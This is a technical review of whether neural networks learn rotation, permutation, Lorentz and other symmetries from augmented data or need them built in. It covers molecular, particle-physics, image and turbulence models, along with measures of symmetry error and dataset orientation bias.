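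VoxMol, a three-dimensional convolutional network with 111 million parameters, learns to remove noise from molecules represented as density on a grid of small cubes, called voxels. It was trained on 1.1 million drug-like molecules, augmented with 16 rotations built from quarter turns, which map the grid onto itself. VoxMol therefore had to learn only these 16 rotations, while Proteína had to learn all rotations. VoxMol's symmetry share fell from about 80% to about 2% within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, even with 1% of the data. By step 50,000 it had risen again to 5 to 10%.

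The symmetry error's share of VoxMol's loss rose because the rest of the loss kept shrinking while the symmetry error levelled off or fell slowly. If the symmetry error stays constant and the rest of the loss falls to a fifth, a share of 2% becomes 9%. The same thing happened more mildly in EScAIP, where the share rose from 0.1% to 0.3% before falling to a final 0.006%. With 500 or 5,000 training structures, however, EScAIP's symmetry error itself kept growing late in training, which looks like overfitting.

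Shen and colleagues' headline result is that symmetry error falls to 2% of the loss or less within 10,000 steps, but this is a low point, and the share is higher by the end of training. They put the final share below 5% for Proteína and VoxMol, although their curves show about 6% for Proteína at its worst flow time and up to 10% for VoxMol at step 50,000. The measurements also come from small samples of 64 validation molecules for EScAIP and 24 proteins for Proteína.

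### EScAIP has little to learn

The lowest of the three curves, EScAIP's, is the least informative about ordinary networks. EScAIP computes all its internal features from quantities that rotation leaves unchanged, so only its last layer can break the symmetry. For each atom, that layer takes the direction vector to each neighbouring atom, multiplies its x-, y- and z-components by numbers computed from the internal features, and adds up the results. It can break the symmetry because it computes these numbers with a separate set of weights for each component.

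Suppose the x-weights give 1.0 for a pair of atoms and the y-weights give 1.2. When the pair lies along the x-axis, the predicted force has strength 1.0, and after a quarter turn it has strength 1.2. The forces are equivariant exactly when the three sets of weights are equal, provided the features vary enough to reveal any difference between them. Shen and colleagues prove that, with the other layers fixed, the symmetry error lies between two constant multiples of the squared differences among the weights. This is the same kind of penalty as the v²d² in the swap example. During training, the symmetry error and the squared differences had a rank correlation of 0.99.

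Shen and colleagues also trained EScAIP without augmentation, following the original recipe. The model could still learn the symmetry, because fitting the x-, y- and z-components amounts to solving three regression problems with the same features. If the molecules in the dataset point in all directions, the three problems have nearly the same answer. In fluid dynamics, *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) similarly finds that symmetry error falls as the number of training samples grows, with or without explicit augmentation.

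The EScAIP result is therefore weak evidence about how well augmentation works. Proteína and VoxMol are better tests because neither computes its features from rotation-invariant quantities. Their symmetry error fell about as early as EScAIP's, which supports the claim about speed, but their remaining error was much larger.

### Why the symmetry comes early

Shen and colleagues attribute the early fall to the shape of the loss. At any point in training, the loss curves sharply in some directions of weight space and gently in others. The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Gradient descent must take steps short enough for the most sharply curved direction, so a large condition number slows progress along the gently curved ones. For the sample (1, 0.9) → 1.9, the condition number was 361, and the asymmetry lay in the gently curved direction.

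In the three molecular networks, the symmetry seems easier to learn than the rest of the task. The researchers separately computed the curvature of the two parts of the loss, the error of the averaged prediction and the symmetry error, for each network at step 500. The condition numbers for these two errors were, respectively, about 1 billion and 1 million in EScAIP, 20 billion and 100 million in Proteína, and 5 billion and 600 million in VoxMol. By this measure, the symmetry error is better conditioned by a factor of roughly 1,000 in EScAIP, 100 to 200 in Proteína and 10 in VoxMol.

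These figures cover only a small part of each network at one early moment. The calculation used 33,000 of EScAIP's weights, 1,500 of Proteína's and 6,900 of VoxMol's, all at or near the output, and it left out directions of negative curvature. The size of the advantage also doesn't predict the speed of learning. VoxMol's advantage was about a hundredth of EScAIP's, yet its symmetry error fell in the same range of steps. Conditioning probably contributes to the speed, but a simpler cause may be that every training example contains some information about the symmetry, while only a few contain information about a particular kind of bond.

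### What a small share leaves open

According to Shen and colleagues, the share of the loss due to symmetry error shows how much loss training a symmetric model would have avoided, in an idealised comparison that ignores differences in efficiency. They support this by arguing that when the symmetry error is small, the gradient of the total loss tends to be close to the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss, so the network trains almost as if it were its own orbit average. Their bounds on the difference between the two gradients can be weak, but in practice the symmetry error's share of the loss correlated with its share of the gradient. The correlation was 0.75 for EScAIP and between 0.23 and 0.95 for Proteína, depending on the flow time.

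But the orbit average of an ordinary network differs from a network with the symmetry built in. If an ordinary network has a loss of 1.00, of which 2% is symmetry error, averaging its outputs would lower the loss to 0.98. An equivariant architecture trained on the same data might reach 0.5 or get stuck at 1.5, and the 2% is compatible with either. A symmetry error of a few per cent of the loss therefore does not rule out a gap as large as the factor of two that Brehmer and colleagues found with fresh data. Shen and colleagues trained no equivariant networks for comparison, arguing that differences in implementation would confound the result.

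This is because learning a symmetry can make a network less accurate in a way that symmetry error doesn't measure. A network that has to learn the same physics in many orientations may learn less of the physics, which increases the error of its averaged prediction. Likewise, averaging made the weights in the swap example symmetric but not correct.

A network that has learned nothing can still have a small symmetry error. For example, a network that predicts zero force on every atom is exactly equivariant but has a large total loss. The symmetry error's share of the total loss is therefore most informative once that loss is low, and by then the shares of VoxMol and Proteína had risen again.

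### Errors by angular type

In March 2026, the laboratory in Lausanne that develops PET published a more detailed set of diagnostics. PET, the Point-Edge Transformer, takes in distances and direction vectors and learns rotation symmetry through augmentation. The Lausanne group measured its equivariance error as

A(x) = √( mean of |f(gx)|² − |f̄(x)|² ),

where the mean runs over rotations and reflections g, and f̄ is the group-averaged prediction. The four outputs in the earlier example have a mean square of 1.115, and the square of their mean is 1.1025. The difference is again 0.0125, so A is about 0.11. This is the square root of the quantity that Shen and colleagues use, and the root makes the same asymmetry look larger. The root-mean-square error in the example is about 0.27, so A is 41% of the error, although symmetry error is only 17% of the loss.

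The group's other diagnostic sorts any number inside the network by how it varies as the input rotates. The idea is easiest to see with rotations in a plane. Suppose that turning the input by an angle θ changes some internal feature according to

h(θ) = 2 + cos θ + 0.2 cos 2θ.

The constant part behaves like a scalar, the part that completes one cycle per turn behaves like a component of a vector, and the part that completes two cycles has angular order 2. Their mean squares are 4, 0.5 and 0.02, so the feature is about 88% scalar, 11% vector and 0.4% order 2. In three dimensions, more complicated functions replace the cosines, but the mean square still splits into one contribution per order. Each order also has two versions that behave in opposite ways under reflection.

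An output, such as EScAIP's forces, can have the right angular type and still not be equivariant. Each force component is a sum of direction-vector components weighted by invariant numbers, so it always varies as a vector component should. But if the weights for x and y differ, the three components don't form a vector that rotates with the molecule. This fault shows up in the equivariance error but not in the sorting by angular type.

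For the trained PET model, the median ratio of symmetry error to total error was 10% for energies, 31% for forces and 26% for stresses (the stress describes how the energy changes when the material is stretched or sheared). Squaring these ratios makes them roughly comparable to Shen and colleagues' figures and gives about 1%, 10% and 7% of the squared error. By this measure, PET's forces are much further from exact symmetry than EScAIP's and closer to the level of VoxMol's reconstructions. The Lausanne group describes the symmetry errors as much smaller than the model's error, which fits the energies better than the forces.

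Symmetry error also tends to be large where the prediction is bad for other reasons. The group applied the same diagnostics to PoLAr-MAE, a network that labels points along particle tracks in neutrino detectors and also trains on randomly rotated data. Rotating an event usually left the labels unchanged. The labels that did change were mostly in fine structures such as branching points, where the classification was unreliable anyway.

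### A slower training history

PET's training is less smooth than the early falls in the other three networks would suggest. At first, low angular orders dominate throughout the network, partly because its inputs are only scalars and vectors. Higher orders soon appear in the internal features, especially those that describe pairs of atoms. The curves change suddenly after about 20 epochs, and the outputs closely approximate the symmetries they should have only towards the end of training. The stress contains a part of order 2, which PET learns only in this late stage.

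This is consistent with the early dips, because a network can quickly remove most of an initially large asymmetry and still need much longer to represent a particular output well. How long it needs depends on the output's angular type, and Shen and colleagues studied no output that resembles the stress.

The Lausanne group tested this dependence with two targets chosen to be hard for PET. One was a pseudoscalar, a number that stays the same under rotation but changes sign in a mirror. The group computed it from the atomic positions in 1,000 distorted copies of bromochlorofluoromethane, a five-atom molecule. For about 120 epochs, neither the prediction error nor the symmetry error improved. Then mirror-sensitive features appeared across the network and both errors fell steeply. The delay occurs because a pseudoscalar has to combine at least three independent vectors, and PET starts by processing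 each direction vector separately. Gradients stay weak until the network forms the right combinations.

The other target was the part of a molecule's electron density with angular order 8. The standard PET model made no progress on it in 2,000 epochs. Its symmetry error fell as its predictions approached zero, even though it had not learned the target. Adding angular features up to order 2 to the input did not help, but adding them up to order 4 did. So for some targets, more rotated copies would not help, because the network cannot form the features it needs.

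### What the hidden layers learn

A network can produce symmetric outputs without having symmetric hidden layers. In PET, the features entering the final linear layer contain a good deal of angular content that isn't needed to predict the target, and that layer filters it out. When the Lausanne group refitted the layer with an explicit penalty on asymmetry, most outputs improved only modestly, which suggests that ordinary augmented training had already made the layer a good filter.

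A linear output layer can discard whatever is not equivariant in the last hidden layer, as PET's does. This weakens an argument by Shen and colleagues about Proteína, which also has a linear output layer. They infer that its last hidden layer must be approximately equivariant because its output is, but that inference would need a direct measurement of the hidden layer to support it.

They did measure VoxMol, averaging the network's internal code for each of 1,000 molecules over its spatial grid to get a list of 512 numbers. They compared these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Two rotated copies of the same molecule had a similarity of 0.64, while two different molecules had 0.58, so the codes were far from invariant. They also failed a test of equivariance, since the code of a rotated molecule and the rotated code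 of the original had a median similarity of 0.6, about the same as for different molecules. VoxMol's outputs are nevertheless nearly symmetric, so its decoder must turn quite different codes into rotated versions of the same molecule.

However, low cosine similarity does not prove that the codes are disorganised. Rotating a molecule might mix the 512 numbers in a consistent way that this test doesn't detect. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* describes TransIP, a transformer in which rotating the input acts on the internal code approximately as a shared orthogonal transformation, a linear map that preserves lengths and angles. But TransIP has an extra training objective that rewards this behaviour, so it shows that an unconstrained transformer can organise its code by rotation, not that augmentation alone would make it do so.

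*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) uses a test that allows for such mixing. It gives each layer an equivariance score and an invariance score. The equivariance score is high if some linear map relates the features of the original images to those of the transformed images. The invariance score is high only if the features also stay aligned without any such map. The test was applied to ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, using rotations of up to 15 degrees combined with slight shifts and rescaling. Both scores settled within the first 10 epochs, or about 3,900 steps at the batch size used, which is in the same range as the early dips in the molecular networks.

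Equivariance was highest in the early layers, at about 0.95, and declined with depth, while invariance rose from 0.11 to 0.34. Augmentation increased both, raising the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62 in the deeper layers and the invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41 in the deepest layer. Lin and colleagues conclude that augmentation makes features more tolerant of a transformation without erasing the spatial information in them.

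## Which symmetries can be learned by augmentation

Whether a network can learn a symmetry from augmented data depends largely on how many versions of an input the group can produce that differ enough to noticeably change the network's prediction. Reflection gives a molecule only one new version. Rotation gives infinitely many, but those separated by a small angle are nearly identical. If a molecule turns by a thousandth of a degree, a smooth network makes almost the same prediction as before, so it doesn't need to train on both versions.

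### Counting the copies

Bigi and colleagues roughly estimate how many transformed copies of a structure would cover its orbit when training an interatomic potential. They space the copies about 0.1 ångström apart because they assume that the learned energy can change substantially when an atom moves that far.

For inversion, which sends every atom to the opposite side of a central point, the answer is two: the original and its inverted copy.

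The estimate for rotations uses the farthest atom that matters within one layer of the network, about 4 Å from the central atom. As the structure turns, this atom can reach any point on a sphere with an area of 4π × 4² ≈ 201 Å². Each rotated copy covers a patch of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 Å², so about 20,000 copies cover the sphere.

Learning translations in open space by augmentation would need infinitely many copies of each training example. In a crystal that repeats every 10 Å in each direction, shifts of 0.1 Å give 100 steps along each side of the cell, or 100³ = 1 million positions. Even with a copy at every position, the model would not work on coordinates outside the range used in training.

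For permutations, an atom with 30 neighbours has 30! possible orderings of them, or about 3 × 10³².

Bigi and colleagues consider 20,000 copies attainable, a million impractical and 30! infeasible. The two symmetries that are hardest to learn from augmented data are also the easiest to build in. Using relative positions builds in translation symmetry, and summing over neighbours makes their order irrelevant. Inversion is so easy to learn that some designers of rotation-equivariant networks save computation by not enforcing it.

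These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The count for rotations covers the position of a single atom, but the structure can still spin about the line from the centre to that atom. A second atom 4 Å from this line would travel round a circle of about 25 Å, giving some 250 steps for each of the 20,000 positions. The full count is about 5 million, more than the million that Bigi and colleagues consider impractical for translations. Halving the spacing to 0.05 Å would multiply both totals by eight. The estimates are therefore precise enough to rank inversion, rotations and permutations, but not to rank rotations against translations in a small cell.

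It also treats each structure as if its own copies had to cover the whole orbit. As Bigi and colleagues note, large datasets contain similar atomic environments in different orientations, which all help. If 100,000 molecules contain a methyl group, that group may appear in 100,000 orientations before augmentation. Proteína, for example, lost most of its symmetry error before training repeated any protein.

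A symmetry with a small orbit is not always easy to learn. Inversion only doubles the data, but PET was slow to learn the target that changes sign under mirror reflection.

### Approximate symmetry needs fewer copies

The size of the group matters less if the symmetry only has to be approximate. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, study how many elements of a finite group one must average a model's outputs over. For a sufficiently rich class of models, exact symmetry requires all |G| of them. To reduce the mean squared asymmetry to a fraction ε of its original value, it is enough to average over about

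(8/3) · log|G| / ε

well-chosen elements, where log is the natural logarithm. For the 30! orderings of 30 neighbours, log|G| is about 75. Reducing the squared asymmetry to 1% therefore takes at most about 20,000 orderings instead of 3 × 10³².

The factor log|G| is needed to guarantee the result for every model in the class at once. For a single given model, averaging over n random group elements reduces the expected squared asymmetry to 1/n of its original value, regardless of the group's size.

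This doesn't make permutations easy to learn, because the theorem is about averaging the outputs of a trained model. Tahmasebi and Weber leave augmentation to future work. A network trained on a few orderings may be wrong about most of the others, and averaging wrong predictions makes them consistent but not correct, as in the swap example.

### Exact grids and random rotations

For models that are polynomials in the atomic coordinates, a theorem can replace the rough count. In *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models*, Klintebäck, Ortner and Silberman (2026) prove the rates for grids and random rotations in least-squares fits. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* uses these rates.

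Suppose a prediction should not depend on the input's orientation θ in the plane, but the model contains terms in cos θ, cos 2θ and so on up to cos Kθ. With three copies of each example, rotated 120 degrees apart, the three values of cos θ add up to zero, and so do those of cos 2θ. But cos 3θ has the same value in all three copies, so it is indistinguishable from a constant on this data. Four evenly spaced copies cancel cos 3θ but not cos 4θ. Cancelling every term up to cos Kθ takes K + 1 evenly spaced copies.

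When every asymmetric term averages to zero over the copies of each example, least squares gives these terms no weight. The target and the best symmetric model's prediction are the same for every copy, so the model's error is too, and terms that average to zero can't help fit a constant error. Klintebäck and colleagues show that the augmented fit is then identical to the fit of a model with built-in symmetry, provided there are enough data to determine all the coefficients.

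A grid that is slightly too coarse may not help at all. In tests with three particles on a circle, refining the grid did not meaningfully reduce the symmetry error until the grid's degree exceeded the model's, at which point the error vanished. A fine enough grid also worked when one particle had the same position in every training example, so that the unaugmented data could not determine the model.

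In three dimensions the grids grow quickly with polynomial degree. Klintebäck and colleagues list grids of 11 rotations for degree 2, 300 for degree 9, 960 for degree 14, 12,648 for degree 21 and 207,576 for degree 51.

The number of rotations in an exact grid must grow at least as fast as the cube of the degree n. If a grid has fewer rotations than there are independent polynomial functions of a rotation with degree up to n/2, some combination of these functions is zero at every rotation in the grid but not zero everywhere. Its square has degree at most n and a positive average over all rotations, but its average over the grid is zero. An exact grid for degree n therefore needs at least as many rotations as there are such functions, and their number grows as n³. For degree 14 there are 680, so the grid of 960 rotations is at most about 41% larger than necessary.

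Random rotations have no such threshold, but Klintebäck and colleagues consider their inverse-square-root convergence too slow for simulations that have to conserve angular momentum.

*Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* gives the example of a product of four angular functions of order 2, which has 5⁴ = 625 coefficients, but only five combinations of them are invariant under rotation. A model with built-in symmetry has to fit only those five, while a model trained with augmentation also needs enough data to suppress the other 620. The comparison is less direct for neural networks. Orb-v3, which doesn't enforce rotation symmetry, has fewer parameters than several equivariant competitors. An ordinary network also isn't a polynomial of fixed degree, so no finite grid is guaranteed to make it exactly symmetric.

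### Boosts and particle jets

Besides rotations, special relativity includes boosts, which change to the viewpoint of an observer moving at constant velocity. Rotations and boosts together generate the Lorentz group. The strength of a boost is often given as γ, the factor by which it multiplies the energy of a particle at rest. γ has no upper limit, and boosts in the same direction combine like translations along an infinite line, so there is likewise no uniform distribution over them. Anyone who augments with boosts therefore has to choose a cut-off, and the training data contain no examples beyond it.

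Lorentz symmetry matters for jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce at the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists train networks called jet taggers to identify the particle that started each jet. *Lorentz symmetry in self-supervised representation learning* (2026) describes experiments that use random boosts and rotations as augmentations to encourage a network to represent a jet the same way before and after the transformation.

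Strong boosts also cause problems for networks with the symmetry built in. *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?* (2026) limits its main tests to γ ≤ 5 because its dataset covers stronger boosts poorly and numerical errors matter more there. It studies L-GATr, a transformer whose internal features transform the same way as energy and momentum. The equivariance error of these features rose from about 0.000005% after the input layer to about 1% over the next twelve layers, which is consistent with accumulated rounding errors.

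A network can also be made Lorentz-equivariant without sampling boosts. In LLoCa (Favaro, Gerhartz and colleagues, *Lorentz-Equivariance without Limitations*, 2025), a small equivariant network predicts a reference frame for each particle. The frame rotates and boosts along with the jet, so the particle's momentum in that frame stays the same. An ordinary network can then process these momenta, provided it converts information passed between particles from one particle's frame to the other's. Replacing the predicted frames with one random frame for the whole jet turns the method into ordinary augmentation. *Lorentz Local Canonicalization* (2025) reports that two established jet taggers consistently improved when LLoCa made them equivariant, though training took some extra time.

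*Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers* (Favaro, Plehn and colleagues, 2026) compares several architectures on datasets of about 100 million simulated jets. On a dataset with ten classes of jet, a plain transformer classified 85.5% of jets correctly after 9 hours of training. LLoCa reached 86.4% in 12 hours, and a slimmer version of L-GATr reached 86.6% in 16 hours, making about 8% fewer errors than the plain transformer. Across the paper's datasets, the equivariant networks did better only where the jet's geometry was relevant to the task.

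The study found that a plain transformer still lags behind with 100 million jets. It varied the architecture and its size but not the amount of augmentation, so it doesn't show how much of the gap boosted copies of the jets would close.

A boosted copy of a recorded jet may also differ slightly from what the detector would have recorded for a boosted jet, because the experiment breaks Lorentz symmetry. The beam direction leaves only rotations about the beam and boosts along it as symmetries, and the detector effectively breaks those too. Equivariant taggers account for this by taking reference directions, such as the beam's, as extra inputs, which lets them learn how the experiment departs from the symmetry.

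### Energy conservation

There is no simple way to use augmentation to teach energy conservation to models that predict forces directly. A rotated structure can serve as a new training example because the correct forces on it are known. Energy conservation constrains how forces change from one structure to the next, so it provides no transformed copy with known forces.

A model can be exactly equivariant under rotation and still predict forces that don't conserve energy. For example, suppose a model in two dimensions predicts the force (−y, x) at the point (x, y). This force rotates with the particle's position, so the model is equivariant. But the force does 2π units of work on the particle in each counterclockwise lap of the unit circle, so the particle keeps gaining energy.

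The force's derivatives show that it does not conserve energy. Its x-component changes at a rate of −1 as y increases, while its y-component changes at a rate of +1 as x increases. These two rates would be equal if the force conserved energy. Bigi and colleagues apply the same condition to a structure of 30 atoms, which has 90 force components and 90 coordinates. The resulting 90 × 90 table of derivatives has 8,010 off-diagonal entries, which must match in pairs.

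One could penalise the mismatch during training, but Bigi and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding in practice. Training on the second derivatives of the energy would also teach the model the condition, but it requires additional reference data. Models that predict forces directly can instead learn approximate conservation from datasets that contain many closely neighbouring structures.

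### Symmetries that the data show only in part

Data may show a symmetry for some kinds of input but not for others. A child who has seen toys from every side but a wardrobe only from the front can probably still recognise the wardrobe when it lies on its back. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, asked whether ordinary networks can generalise this way.

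In one experiment, a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer were trained on handwritten digits rotated to evenly spaced angles. The training set included every angle for nine of the digits but left out the upright pose for the tenth. With eight angles, all three networks did well on new images in familiar poses but much worse on the missing pose, and training for more than 1,000 epochs did not help. Accuracy on the missing pose improved with more angles, and with enough angles the networks succeeded.

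Perin and Deny explain this using the theory of very wide networks, which behave like kernel regression, so the training images most similar to a test image tend to influence its prediction most. For an upright 5, these include 5s tilted to either side and upright examples of other digits. With eight angles, the nearest 5s are tilted by 45 degrees, and an upright 3 may resemble the upright 5 more than they do. With many angles, the training set includes slightly tilted 5s that are similar enough to determine the prediction. Whether the network learns the symmetry therefore depends on how different the classes are and how densely the training set samples each orbit.

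In this account, the network fills in the missing pose from nearby poses of the same digit. It doesn't learn from the other nine digits that rotation leaves a digit's identity unchanged. If the same holds for atoms, other environments in a large dataset can stand in for rotated copies of an environment only when they are similar to it. A thousand orientations of a methyl group may teach the network little about other orientations of a rare metal complex that appears in only one.

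Full augmentation avoids the problem by rotating every example, including the rare ones. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* measures the benefit in small models that predict how a scene will change. An ordinary network was trained on a limited range of orientations without augmentation. Its median error in the worst unfamiliar orientations was 12.7 times that in familiar ones in two dimensions, and 17.2 times in three. Augmentation over the whole symmetry group reduced the ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46. An equivariant network has a ratio of 1 by construction.

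A ratio of 1 means that the error is the same everywhere, but that error can still be large. In the three-dimensional test, the equivariant network's squared error was about 43% of the error from predicting no change, and larger ordinary networks fitted the familiar orientations at least as well.

### One label for an image, or one for every pixel

The type of output matters as well as the type of symmetry. An image classifier gives a single label, which stays the same when the image rotates, so the network can discard the orientation. A segmentation network labels every pixel, and those labels have to rotate with the image, so it has to keep track of the orientation through to its output.

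*Equivariance versus Augmentation for Spherical Images* (Gerken, Carlsson and colleagues, 2022), an early comparison, found a large difference between the two tasks. It projected handwritten digits onto a sphere, trained rotation-equivariant networks on unrotated images and ordinary convolutional networks on randomly rotated ones, then tested both on rotated images.

In classification, a large ordinary network trained with augmentation nearly matched an equivariant network with 150,000 parameters, reaching 97.49% accuracy compared with 97.64%. The ordinary network ran faster but needed many more training images, so its training took 26 hours, compared with 15 for the equivariant network on the same type of graphics processor.

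In segmentation, augmentation did not match built-in equivariance. Gerken and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a share of their combined area, excluding the background. An equivariant network with 204,000 parameters reached 78.28% on this measure with 60,000 training images. The ordinary networks levelled off well below that, even with 5.5 million parameters and up to 1.2 million images. The equivariant network also stayed ahead when each sphere carried four digits, or an item of clothing instead of a digit.

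Gerken and colleagues conclude that augmentation can't overcome the advantage of equivariant networks on tasks like this one. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that the ordinary networks' disadvantage probably wasn't due to a shortage of orientations. These networks did about as well with 240,000 images as with 1.2 million, when each of the ten digits appeared in roughly 120,000 random orientations.

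The networks are a more likely explanation. They could segment the digits when both training and test images were unrotated, and the larger ones did slightly better than the equivariant network. But they worked on a flat map of the sphere, which distorts shapes near the poles as a world map distorts Greenland. A convolutional filter that recognises a stroke near the equator doesn't fit the same stroke near a pole, so the weight sharing that normally helps these networks suited the sphere poorly. Gerken and colleagues chose such networks to isolate the effect of augmentation, and suggested repeating the comparison with ordinary networks adapted to the sphere.

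## Data that already contain the rotations, and data that favour one orientation

When Gerken and colleagues trained and tested on only unrotated images, the larger ordinary networks did slightly better than the equivariant one. The rule connecting images to labels was as symmetric as before, but the images no longer came in every orientation.

A rule is symmetric if it is invariant or equivariant. A dataset is symmetric if x and gx are equally likely to occur in it, for every x and every g in the group. The rule can be symmetric even when the dataset is not. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2026) call this distributional symmetry breaking. They point out that theoretical results on the benefits of symmetry almost always assume symmetric data, including those of Elesedy and Zaidi, Mei and colleagues, and Tahmasebi and Jegelka.

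Suppose a machine has to sort metal rods into short ones of 10 mm and long ones of 11 mm. Turning a rod doesn't change its length, so the sorting rule is invariant to rotation. But in the training data, every short rod lies flat and every long rod stands upright. If we describe each rod by its width and height, the short rods are all at (10, 0) and the long ones at (0, 11), almost 15 mm apart. A network can sort them by orientation without measuring their length.

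Augmentation with quarter turns adds short rods at (0, 10) and long rods at (11, 0). Short and long rods in the same orientation are now only 1 mm apart, so the network has to learn to measure length, which is harder. A network that relies on orientation may well make fewer mistakes on new rods in the usual orientations, but it gets every rod wrong if someone turns them all by 90 degrees.

A network with built-in symmetry can't use the orientation either. If f is equivariant and rotations preserve length, then |f(gx) − gy| = |g f(x) − gy| = |f(x) − y|, so rotating a training example changes neither its loss nor its gradient, whatever the weights. Lawrence and colleagues conclude that an equivariant network learns exactly the same weights whichever way each training example faces.

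### Turbulence as a source of rotations

A turbulent flow contains eddies of many sizes and orientations, so similar structures appear rotated even without augmentation. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* tests how much of the rotation symmetry an ordinary network can learn from such data. The data come from a detailed simulation of flow between two parallel walls. A convolutional network receives the velocities on a coarse grid and must reconstruct them on a grid four times as fine in each direction. The symmetry group consists of the 24 rotations of a cube, which map the grid onto itself.

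In one study, researchers cut boxes of fluid from the middle of a channel, where the turbulence is similar in all directions, and from near a wall, where it depends much more on direction. The equivariance error fell in both places as the number of training samples grew, but it fell faster in mid-channel because each sample there covers a wider range of orientations.

With 1,500 samples and no augmentation, the equivariance error was 0.0034 in mid-channel and 0.017 near the wall, in units of the flow's average speed. Augmentation reduced these errors to 0.0020 and 0.0055, so it helped more near the wall, where the data contained fewer of the rotations. Orientation probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the flow near the wall is also harder to reconstruct, with a prediction loss three times that in mid-channel.

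The variety of the samples matters as well as their number. *Implicit Augmentation from Distributional Symmetry in Turbulence Super-Resolution* (Balla, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in an earlier version of the experiment, three boxes from a single instant gave about the same equivariance error in mid-channel as 100 successive snapshots of one box. Successive snapshots add little variety because they show much the same eddies, slightly moved.

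A lower equivariance error didn't always mean better predictions. Near the wall, augmentation cut the equivariance error by two thirds but left the loss on later snapshots of the same flow at 0.0057. A network with the 24 rotations built in reached 0.0055 with about a seventh of the parameters. It had the lowest loss, or tied for it, in every test. The paper reports that this network's lead over augmentation grows when the flow changes, but the published losses don't show this consistently. For networks trained in mid-channel, the lead was about 6% on the same flow and less than 2% on a faster flow or near the wall.

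*Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (McConkey, Balla and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage for built-in symmetry on a related task. Engineers often simulate only the large eddies of a flow and use a separate model, called a subgrid closure, for the stress caused by eddies too small for the grid. The researchers trained convolutional networks to predict this stress on up to 900 boxes from each part of the channel.

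On the full near-wall dataset, the networks trained with and without augmentation had almost the same validation loss, so the flow had made augmentation nearly redundant, although the unaugmented network still had a higher equivariance error. The equivariant network had a lower loss than both at every dataset size. Its correlation between predicted and true stress was 0.76 near the wall and 0.87 in mid-channel, compared with 0.70 and 0.81 for the augmented network. The equivariant network had 47,000 parameters and the augmented one 95,000.

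These results come from a single training run per configuration, and which network does better depends on its size. Above about 600,000 parameters, the augmented network had the lower loss. McConkey and colleagues consider networks that large too slow to be practical, because a simulation has to run the closure at every grid point. But for equal running time, the augmented network was more accurate at smaller sizes too. They attribute this partly to less optimised software for equivariant convolutions.

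In the same study, augmentation made some networks slightly worse. These networks predicted the stress from the flow at a single point, and an exactly equivariant version did even worse. McConkey and colleagues suggest that a single point contains too little information for symmetry to help. Another possible reason is that the training and validation data both came from near the wall, where the direction of the flow may help predict the stress. Augmentation and built-in symmetry both remove that cue.

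### Testing a dataset for preferred orientations

Lawrence and colleagues measure distributional symmetry breaking by training a small network to tell original examples from rotated ones. They leave half the dataset as it is, randomly rotate each example in the other half, and test the network on examples it hasn't seen. Accuracy stays at 50% if all orientations are equally common, because rotation then makes no detectable difference, and can approach 100% if all examples have the same orientation.

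For a finite group, the maximum accuracy is lower. Suppose all images are upright and the group consists of rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A quarter of the rotated images then remain upright. They make up an eighth of the test set, and no classifier can tell them from the originals, so the best possible accuracy is 87.5%. On MNIST, the classifier reached 86.9%.

The test showed strong alignment in several benchmarks for three-dimensional data. Accuracy was 98.3% on QM9, a set of about 133,000 small molecules, and 93.9% on ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer-designed shapes of everyday objects. In QM9, the alignment probably comes from the software that generated the molecular structures. On OC20, a dataset of molecules on catalyst surfaces, accuracy was about 99%, probably because the surfaces all lie in the same plane.

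The same test works for permutations. Shuffling the atoms in the training data had worsened a language model that writes crystal structures as text, although the order of the atoms has no physical meaning. Lawrence and colleagues' classifier distinguished shuffled lists from the originals with 95% accuracy, which suggests that the original lists follow a convention that the language model could exploit.

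A low score doesn't rule out a useful alignment. If there are equal numbers of short and long rods, half the rods lie flat both before and after random quarter turns. To recognise that someone has turned a flat rod, the classifier has to notice that it is 11 mm long, which is as hard as the original sorting task. Lawrence and colleagues found this problem with points on two interleaved spirals. When each spiral had its own height, the height revealed the label, but the test's accuracy was only about 50%.

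A high score also does not mean that the orientation is useful for the task. Lawrence and colleagues therefore measure how well orientation alone predicts the label. A small, untrained equivariant network assigns an orientation to each input, and a second network predicts the label from that orientation. They repeat this with randomly rotated inputs and compare the two results as a ratio. A ratio near 1 means that the original orientation reveals little about the label.

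The ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for three QM9 properties and 1.41 for ModelNet40. It rose to 3.54 in a deliberately extreme case, where the researchers rotated each molecule so that its dipole moment, the quantity to be predicted, always pointed along the same axis. In that case, an ordinary network without augmentation beat an equivariant one. Lawrence and colleagues have not established a threshold above which symmetry becomes harmful.

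### Why an invariant rule isn't enough

Lawrence and colleagues return to linear regression with an invariant target to see how asymmetric data can change the theory. When there are more samples than features, augmentation still helps in ordinary least squares. In the swap problem with 13 samples, it more than halves the expected error above the noise level, no matter how the inputs are correlated.

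Test-time averaging is less safe. Let ρ be the correlation between s, the sum of the two inputs, and d, their difference. For 13 samples, Lawrence and colleagues' formula for the expected error after averaging becomes

0.1σ² / (1 − ρ²).

With symmetric data, ρ is 0 and the result is the same as before. With ρ = 0.9, the error after averaging is about 0.53σ², more than twice the 0.2σ² of the ordinary fit. The error is larger because s and d are almost proportional, so the data barely determine how to divide the weight between them. A bad division adds little error as long as the model uses both, but averaging removes d and keeps only the poorly determined weight on s.

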